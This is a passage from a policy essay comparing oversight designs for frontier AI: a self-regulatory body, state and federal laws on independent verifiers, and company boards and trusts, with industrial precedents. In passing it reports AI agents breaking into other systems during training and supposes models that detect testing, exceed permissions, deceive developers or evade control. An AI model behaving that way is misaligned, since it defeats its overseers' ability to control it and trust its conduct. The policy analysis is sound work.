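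Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Member companies would elect the industry governors, because giving every company a seat would make the board too large and let each one push for rules that hurt its rivals. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

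A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new governor. The candidate would then need separate majorities of the industry governors and the independent governors, and the supervisor could still veto the choice. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and this procedure would probably produce them. But it also lets the companies veto any independent governor after the first group, so a persistent critic of the industry would have little chance of being appointed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises a related worry about FINRA, where public governors' own interests can shift after they join and weaken the board's attention to the public. A formally independent majority would not prevent that.

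The technical staff would draft rules and the board would approve them. An SRO would be tempted to write one adequate set of rules and stop there, so the supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline. If the SRO failed to produce an adequate one, the supervisor could write its own. Thomas would limit this power to subjects listed in the statute and let the courts review its use, since a politicised supervisor might otherwise take over the drafting.

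Separate enforcement staff would audit developers' work, from selecting training data to monitoring models after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass safety evaluations, so the scheme would have covered OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. Thomas expects companies to support enforcement because each wants its rivals examined. That seems right for rules that burden a company's rivals more than itself, but less likely for tests that every company's models might fail, which could include many alignment tests.

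To fund this system, companies that supply computing power would pay a levy and pass it on to their customers. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a share of spending on computing. The levy would cover foreign and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) when they run on American hardware, and no developer could cut off the SRO's funding by withholding a fee. However, Google is both a frontier developer and a major supplier of computing power, so the SRO would still examine one of the companies that pay the levy.

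Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would sit on a committee with their counterparts from other companies and could warn the SRO's board directly. The SRO could require officers who sign off on evaluations to hold a licence, which they would risk losing if they approved a bad evaluation but could keep if they resigned over one and moved to another employer. Licensing is a fairly good idea even if the rest of the design is not adopted, because it would give safety staff some standing independent of their employer.

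Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them or hold board seats. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a closed foreign model only after the SRO had certified the American version. The developer of an open-weight model may have no incentive to cooperate, so the American business deploying it would pay for testing. The supervisor, not the SRO, would regulate these models and keep a register of those it had cleared. A business using a cleared model would have to attest that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. Thomas accepts that determined individuals would still get hold of uncertified models, but he expects the rules to cover most business use.

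All of this needs legislation. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust law. The government could then limit its AI purchases to developers that complied with the group's standards.

### Why an SRO needs a government supervisor

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts limit how far Congress can hand lawmaking to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the whole industry, including their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided them. FINRA resembles the revised scheme because the SEC has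 the final say.

A supervisor that can only accept or reject rules may not satisfy the courts. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the statute behind horse racing's new SRO because the Federal Trade Commission could not rewrite the SRO's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. This is one reason Thomas would let the AI supervisor edit rules as well as veto them.

Enforcement raises the same problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Thomas's April proposal would have let the SRO suspend a developer's model, and a court might apply the same reasoning to a suspension that took effect at once and threatened the developer's business. His July version is legally safer because the supervisor would order suspensions, but an emergency stop would then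 depend on officials whom the president can dismiss. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI could survive constitutional scrutiny. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces it.

Advocates nevertheless think a private board now offers more political independence than an agency. The president cannot remove the governors of a private nonprofit, so a president who disliked a test result could dismiss CAISI's director but not the SRO's board. Thomas regards the board as the strongest available protection against abrupt policy changes when a new administration takes office.

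The nondelegation doctrine also limits this protection. The supervisor must control the SRO's rules for the scheme to be lawful, and the president controls the supervisor. In Thomas's design, the supervisor could also reject the budget and veto new governors. A hostile administration could therefore block rules and slowly change the board's membership, though it could not easily stop the staff from examining a model and reaching an unwelcome conclusion. The protection is still worth having for alignment, even though it is stronger for findings than for rules.

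Congress could also lose the protection by making the board too official. It set up the PCAOB, an accounting regulator, as a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides agreed that the regulator counted as part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Supreme Court struck down part of its members' protection from removal. Thomas would let the supervisor veto governors but not choose them, which should help. His suggestion that the statute might name the first independent governors is riskier.

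### The record in chemicals, nuclear power and electricity

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without a supervisor. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by the end of the decade the industry's trade association had adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local residents. At first they did not need anyone outside the industry to certify their compliance, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

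In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They took the emissions that factories must report to the federal government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their data covered about 3,600 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

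Joining was voluntary, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the comparison missed. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, used a statistical method intended to correct for this and found a worse result for the programme. Members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent. Self-regulation without penalties seems to have worked where members already had a strong reason to improve, since an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

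American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other operators, then gives the plant a confidential grade. The chief executives learn one another's results at a private meeting, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* after the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

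In 1980 the average American reactor produced about 56 per cent of its maximum output, and by 2002 it produced about 90 per cent. Unplanned automatic shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members, and the government tightened its own regulation in the same years. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, attribute a 10 per cent gain in operating performance to changes in the electricity market and in who owned the plants.

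Peer pressure from INPO had little effect on the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until a government agency closed the plant. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant's management repeatedly in the 1980s. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of the company's management, and the top executives soon left.

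The electricity grid comes closest to a before-and-after test of government supervision. The industry formed the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a large blackout, and for decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had violated several of NERC's standards and recommended making the standards compulsory. Congress did so in 2005. Since 2007 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved NERC's standards, and violators have faced fines, initially of up to $1 million a day.

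The grid has not had another cascading blackout on the scale of 2003, but such blackouts were already rare, so this is weak evidence that the new system works. The system was also slow to introduce mandatory rules. After cold weather disabled power plants in Texas in 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their equipment against freezing, but did not require it. In February 2021 a worse storm disabled plants again, and millions of people lost power. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

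NERC's procedures partly explain the delay. A new standard normally needs a two-thirds vote of industry participants, and FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but cannot write one itself. Thomas's proposal addresses this weakness by having a supervisor ready to write the rule if the industry body misses the deadline. A ten-year delay would be far worse in AI, where a test can become obsolete within months.

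### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

These cases differ most clearly in whether a government agency could punish a company that ignored its peers. Responsible Care had no such agency to enforce its codes. INPO could rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NERC could rely on FERC after its voluntary standards had failed. No federal agency has an equivalent role for frontier AI. Thomas proposes giving CAISI that role, but CAISI has no permanent leader and no authority to punish anyone. Creating an SRO before it has a competent supervisor would repeat NERC's first four decades, when its standards were voluntary.

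Nuclear operators also had a common interest that AI developers only partly share. A disaster at one AI company could bring severe regulation on all of them, and the leaders who called for a slowdown in September seem to understand this. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost no customers by sharing their methods, while AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and may gain business when a rival fails. Compulsory rules could stop a company from gaining by cutting its testing, but they would do less to make it share what it had learned about its models' faults.

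An SRO also needs something it can measure. Inspectors can count a reactor's shutdowns, and King and Lenox could measure a factory's emissions. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. This is especially true of alignment, since a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Early rules would therefore have to cover developers' practices, such as keeping logs and investigating anomalies. Responsible Care's codes also governed practices, and companies could adopt them without reducing their pollution.

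With few members, a self-regulatory body could examine each company more closely, but its heaviest penalty, barring a company, would be harder to use. Thomas expects about a dozen members and argues that nobody could hide among them as the fraudster Bernie Madoff did among thousands of brokers. The comparison is weak because Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, was well known. If FINRA bars a brokerage, its customers will find another, but barring one of five frontier developers would disrupt millions of users and perhaps the armed forces, and the developer would know this when it negotiated.

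Drawing on financial regulation, former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts a limited role for SROs but thinks they cannot replace public oversight (Steele, 2026, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*). The industrial record supports that position. An SRO could write technical rules and hire examiners faster than most agencies, but the September accord lacks both the compulsory membership and the public enforcer that NERC needed.

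## Licensed private verifiers

Government could license several private organizations with no ties to AI developers and let them compete to examine the developers, instead of giving authority over the whole industry to one self-regulatory body whose board includes industry representatives. California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 for approving these independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire one.

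### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who developed it in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. Private organizations apply for licences to regulate toward those outcomes using their own methods, and every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator. The government monitors the results and withdraws a regulator's licence if its clients keep missing the targets.

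Competition should produce better methods, because a private regulator that finds a cheaper way to prevent accidents will attract clients. But a regulator could also attract clients by being lenient. With cars, the government can catch this by counting the accidents itself.

A government can't judge private verifiers by their record on AI catastrophes. A strict verifier and a careless one would probably both record none for years, so the government would have to compare their methods, which requires the expertise it hoped to get from the verifiers. Comparing methods is also difficult because it "remains notoriously difficult to construct evaluations" that reliably measure what assessors want, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A government that wanted a regulatory market for alignment could set targets for smaller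 failures that are frequent enough to count, such as agents exceeding their permissions, but it would need access to developers' logs to check them.

### Fathom's case for IVOs

Fathom, an American nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, has spent two years turning the idea into legislation. Its article *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets safety standards based on outcomes, licensed expert organizations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer to be verified. In return, they get a signal that customers trust and some legal clarity.

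Fathom supports private verifiers partly because they could adapt faster than legislation. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" in *What They're Saying*, in which Representative Lori Trahan's office collected reactions to the federal bill. A legislature could leave the standard unchanged for years while verifiers changed their tests every few months. Fathom also thinks private organizations can supply technical expertise that government lacks.

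Another argument for Fathom's model is that it separates roles. The developer builds the system, the verifier tests it and the government sets the standard, so no party evaluates its own work. An SRO would both test systems and set the standard.

The laws and bills so far separate testing from standard-setting less clearly. Under both California's new law and the federal bill, would-be verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, and officials approve them. If the official standard is as vague as "acceptable" risk, the benchmarks largely become the standard. Two verifiers could then hold equally dangerous models to different tests, and a developer could choose which verifier to use.

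Some developers now want more than Fathom's voluntary scheme. In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought it too early to say what the tests should be. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by a qualified third party. He listed four risks, including loss of control. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records both positions. It adds that Anthropic would let evaluators publish concerns about a developer's conduct, subject to confidentiality rules.

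### How California rewrote SB 813

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. In 2025 its sponsors replaced the text with a plan for private AI certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Legislators then moved far from that plan, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

Under the 2025 version, California's attorney general would have designated each certifier for a renewable three-year term. Applicants would have had to submit a plan for limiting the risks of the models they certified, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and model autonomy. A certifier would have withdrawn its certificate from any model that stopped meeting its requirements.

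A certificate would also have protected the developer in court. At first the bill made certification an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the injured person proves everything else. An amendment reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

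The January 2026 version dropped the protection. It also renamed the certifiers IVOs and had a new state commission, rather than the attorney general, designate them. By June, the plan was for a seven-member commission, with most members chosen by the governor, to write two levels of standards. The lower would cover compliance with state law. IVOs would assess systems against the higher one for companies that wanted to show they did more than the law required.

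Fathom sponsored the bill, and several AI safety groups supported it. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners so that the governor would not dominate the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee suggested having working groups draft the standards.

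Legislators dropped the commission from the bill but kept the working groups. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September. It gives an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An IVO will need technical staff, and its operations and management must be independent of the companies it assesses. It can accept a market-rate fee from them, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

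No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law mostly gives approved auditors an official mark of quality, much less than the original bill offered. This is probably safer, because certificates that protected developers in court could have done damage when issued by an untested industry. But a developer that expects a bad result now has little reason to ask for an assessment.

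Legislators also narrowed what an audit covers. An earlier draft required auditors to check whether a model met minimum safety and reliability requirements. Under the final text, they check the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors could therefore confirm that a developer investigates strange behaviour without themselves testing how its models behave. IVOs must also show that they can assess a model's risks, but the law does not guarantee that anyone will ask them to.

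The argument for starting this way is that compulsory audits need auditors. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, required annual third-party audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Business groups opposing a different bill, AB 1405, later called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who could perform them and by what standards. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, likewise says that California will need to strengthen its assessment ecosystem.

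AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, covers ordinary AI auditors. It creates a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Auditors must register by 2029. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits".

### Connecticut and Illinois

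Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May 2026, creates a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot in a survey of American IVO laws, and also lists a feasibility study in Virginia and an Ohio bill for voluntary licences.

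A small department can closely supervise five verifiers. Because participation is voluntary, though, the pilot will mostly test companies that expect to pass. It may show whether verifiers can do the work, but it will provide little evidence of how a reluctant developer would treat them.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its requirement that developers follow their own published safety frameworks. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need. They must report significant deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and name everyone who worked on the audit. The developer publishes a summary, and the attorney general can read the report.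 OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

| Law | Who approves the private body | Must developers use one? | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Controls needed to comply with state law; risks of a system or model |
| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency, through a registry | No | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five bodies | No | AI systems, against state risk standards |
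| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer's compliance with the law |

California will approve verifiers that developers don't have to hire, while Illinois will require audits without licensing auditors. A developer could satisfy Illinois by hiring a verifier that California had designated, and under SB 813 the agency must, where practicable, accept audits that meet similar requirements elsewhere, so the two laws might work fairly well together. But an Illinois audit would check compliance, so a developer that followed a weak safety framework could pass.

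### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published in June. The draft would have CAISI license IVOs to examine developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The IVOs would judge whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to a section-by-section summary from Trahan's office.

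After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors reworked these provisions into the FRONTIER Act (2026) and introduced it in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan.

#### Which developers it covers

The bill applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It sorts these companies into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

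| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a third party for an annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

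A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A rich laboratory that sold nothing would therefore never need an IVO, however capable the models it used internally. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would become a problem if better methods made dangerous models much cheaper to train. The bill should allow changes in both directions.

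#### What an IVO would judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, any competent third party without a financial interest in a very large developer could do its annual compliance audit. An IVO would separately judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The IVO is a private body paid by the developer, whereas ARI would reserve the judgment of adequacy for government.

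The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The last two cover much of what people fear from misalignment. The IVO's work would extend to models that a company used only internally.

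An IVO would have to decide whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A technical assessor is poorly placed to apply this test. If a developer predicts that its model will cure several diseases, the IVO must decide how far to believe the prediction and how much risk of disaster the cures would justify. An optimistic enough forecast could justify almost any risk. An IVO could give a firmer answer if the bill required it to estimate only the likelihood of a catastrophe and left the trade-off to officials.

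#### Licences and who grants them

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods current.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This last rule is the closest the bill comes to Hadfield and Clark's idea of judging private regulators by results. It would counteract the temptation to please a paying client, because an IVO that kept quiet about a fault would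 risk losing its licence. It might also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault.

Revocation matters more because the bill shields IVOs from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small organization would struggle to get insurance against billion-dollar claims. But the threat of litigation helps keep financial auditors careful, and under this bill the only comparable threat would be the Under Secretary's power to revoke a license. If the country had only two or three licensed IVOs, an official might hesitate to close one.

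#### The assessment cycle

The developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any significant limits on its access.

An IVO would report at least every six months, and sooner if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording before the government read it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any faults. The IVO would give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate within another seven days. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

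The bill also requires reports between the six-month assessment cycles. If a new capability or a change to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

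Below that emergency level, the bill is weak. It allows penalties of up to $1 million a day if a developer refuses access or fails to answer a report. But a developer that answered and then did little would not clearly violate the section on IVOs, although the published report might embarrass it.

#### Deadlines

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. That would be a short deadline for a new office with no staff. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Trahan's office mentions no budget like the one in the June draft, and fees from large developers would cover only the cost of a registry.

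Existing very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first available one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the office used its full 180 days, the requirement would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest. An administration that disliked the system could delay it further by licensing no IVOs. A fixed start date would prevent this, with a government team doing the assessments if no IVO was ready.

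#### Reception

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted flaws and doubted it would pass easily. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought outside evaluation could quickly build capacity beyond the executive branch and reveal how laboratories use their models internally. Trahan's office chose which reactions to publish, so they lean favourable. Even so, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, asked in its comment that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

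ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident in confidence. But the June draft also protected employees from retaliation, and the bill's summary lists no such protection. This could matter a great deal for alignment, because an IVO can demand records but may need a worried engineer to tell it which ones.

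### Trahan's revisions of November

According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text still to come. Under the update, the government would assign evaluators to developers, evaluators would have guaranteed access, and the Senate would have to confirm the official in charge.

The most important change is that each developer would have to accept the evaluator assigned to it. In July's version, developers could choose their own IVOs, so an IVO known for being strict might have found no clients. The revision removes much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark, and later Fathom, wanted, because evaluators would no longer compete for clients. They could still compete for licences and assignments, which would require satisfying the government. That kind of competition seems better for safety, provided the officials who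 assign evaluators don't give lenient ones to companies the president favours.

The July bill already required timely access, so the new guarantee will make a difference mainly if it limits what developers can withhold as unnecessary or restrict for security reasons. That bill had no procedure for settling disputes over withheld or restricted access during an assessment.

Senate confirmation would make it harder to appoint an unqualified loyalist, because the nominee would have to answer questions in public. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could dismiss a confirmed Under Secretary as easily as an unconfirmed one. A slow confirmation could also leave the post without a permanent holder while developers waited for the first licences.

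### Whose questions the verifiers answer

Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but think legislators are designing it for the wrong customers. Most schemes focus on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants needs to know whether the tool works fairly on its own applicants, and an assessment of biological weapons risk won't help. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organizations used AI in at least one business function.

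They also argue that a finding should apply to a specific version of a system in a specific use. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen applicants in another, and only the second use might justify an independent assessment. A general certificate for the model could give both offices false confidence.

They worry more broadly that formally independent verifiers could still work on the developers' terms. If legislators adopt the developers' view of which risks matter, evaluators will build tests for those risks and train staff to run them, and may later have little to offer people concerned about other risks. Their example is a draft bill from Anthropic under which government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures, but this is fairly weak evidence of developers' influence because California's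 SB 53 had already used similar thresholds in 2025.

Supporters of the narrower design can answer that catastrophic risks are both the most serious and the least subject to outside checks. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the first point when he praises the FRONTIER Act for putting third-party oversight "where the risks are greatest". Other harms already face some outside checks, though imperfect ones. A rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination, and the FDA reviews medical devices that use AI. The people harmed can also often see that something went wrong, whereas if an agent deceives its developer during training, people outside the company may never find out.

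This answer is mostly right for alignment. The summer's incidents at OpenAI happened inside the company, which assessments of customers' systems would not have covered. With so few qualified evaluators, it makes sense to send them first to the companies that nobody else can inspect.

But the critics are right that ordinary overseers often lack access too. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithmic system and could not give state auditors the data they requested reliably, completely or on time. Kalkar and colleagues would require AI developers to share technical information with anyone officially verifying a system built on their models. Congress could add that duty to the FRONTIER Act without sending the Act's few licensed verifiers to inspect every employer's software.

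## Oversight set up by the companies themselves

### The case for company-made oversight

A developer can invite an outside evaluator in within a week or two, whereas the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could not begin compulsory work before mid-2028, even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators among its staff, and by mid-October it had begun giving one team that access. Yoshino and Lemos think that legislation is necessary but structurally slow, and that by the time legislators respond to one generation of technology, companies have moved on.

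The company also holds the evidence, so it can give an overseer access to unreleased models, training records and staff without a dispute over what a statute entitles the overseer to see. Because a company's own overseer exercises no government power, neither *Trump v. Slaughter* nor the nondelegation doctrine limits how well the company can protect it. For example, the company can promise never to dismiss the overseer for an unwelcome finding, and the president cannot overrule that promise.

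However, a company can often take back what it has given, so for each mechanism it is worth asking who could undo it.

| Mechanism | Example | What it can do | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit, within the limits of its promises to two state attorneys general |
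| Trust that elects directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose most of the company's board | A large enough supermajority of shareholders |
| External board | Meta's Oversight Board | Overrule Meta on individual posts | Meta, by letting the funding run out |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic, Apollo Research at OpenAI | Examine models and records, and publish within agreed terms | The developer, by ending the agreement or not renewing it |

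### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

On paper, OpenAI's board was a very strong overseer in 2023. It ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

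The board lost even though it had all the legal authority it needed. Many employees expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors also never said publicly what Altman had been less than candid about, so staff and investors had little reason to side with them.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm's review had found that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or security. If Taylor is right, the board was not trying to restrain the company over safety, but a board that dismissed a chief executive over alignment would still face the same employees and investors.

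OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, and the committee gained the power to delay a release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained promises that the committee would stay within the nonprofit, that it could order safeguards, including a halt to a release, and that Kolter would not sit on the board of the for-profit company. These promises give both attorneys general grounds to object if OpenAI weakens the committee.

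Power over releases is less useful against problems that occur before release, as in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during training and testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier. It isn't clear whether the committee heard those warnings. Part-time directors learn mostly what managers tell them, so such a committee probably needs its own staff or a way for worried employees to contact it directly.

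On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that the company was "pacing our progress", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Altman presented this as the company's own choice, so it shows that OpenAI can restrain itself but is poor evidence that the committee could have forced a halt on unwilling managers.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors. The number they could elect grew in stages, and by July 2026 the trust's appointees held a majority of the board. The trust doesn't test models or approve releases itself, so its influence on alignment depends on what those directors do.

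Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but object that it operates with almost no transparency. Anthropic had not published the governing agreement when they wrote in July, the trustees serve terms of only one year, and shareholders keep little-understood powers to override them. In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

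Some shareholder override is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors would otherwise answer to nobody. But outsiders can't tell how secure the trust is unless they know how large the supermajority must be and who holds the votes. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale will probably require it to disclose more, and will also change who the shareholders are.

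The trust faced a test in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally. Since 2023, the company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors kept going. The revised policy instead relies heavily on published plans and regular risk reports.

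Anthropic broke no rule in making the change. The policy had always allowed the board to approve amendments after consulting the trust. Kaplan's argument is serious, and the trustees may well have agreed with it, in which case the trust did not fail. But the commitment to pause was the one most likely to cost Anthropic money, and it lasted only until the company's leaders decided it no longer made sense. A trust that elects directors can enforce a promise by replacing them later, but this is slow.

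### Meta's Oversight Board

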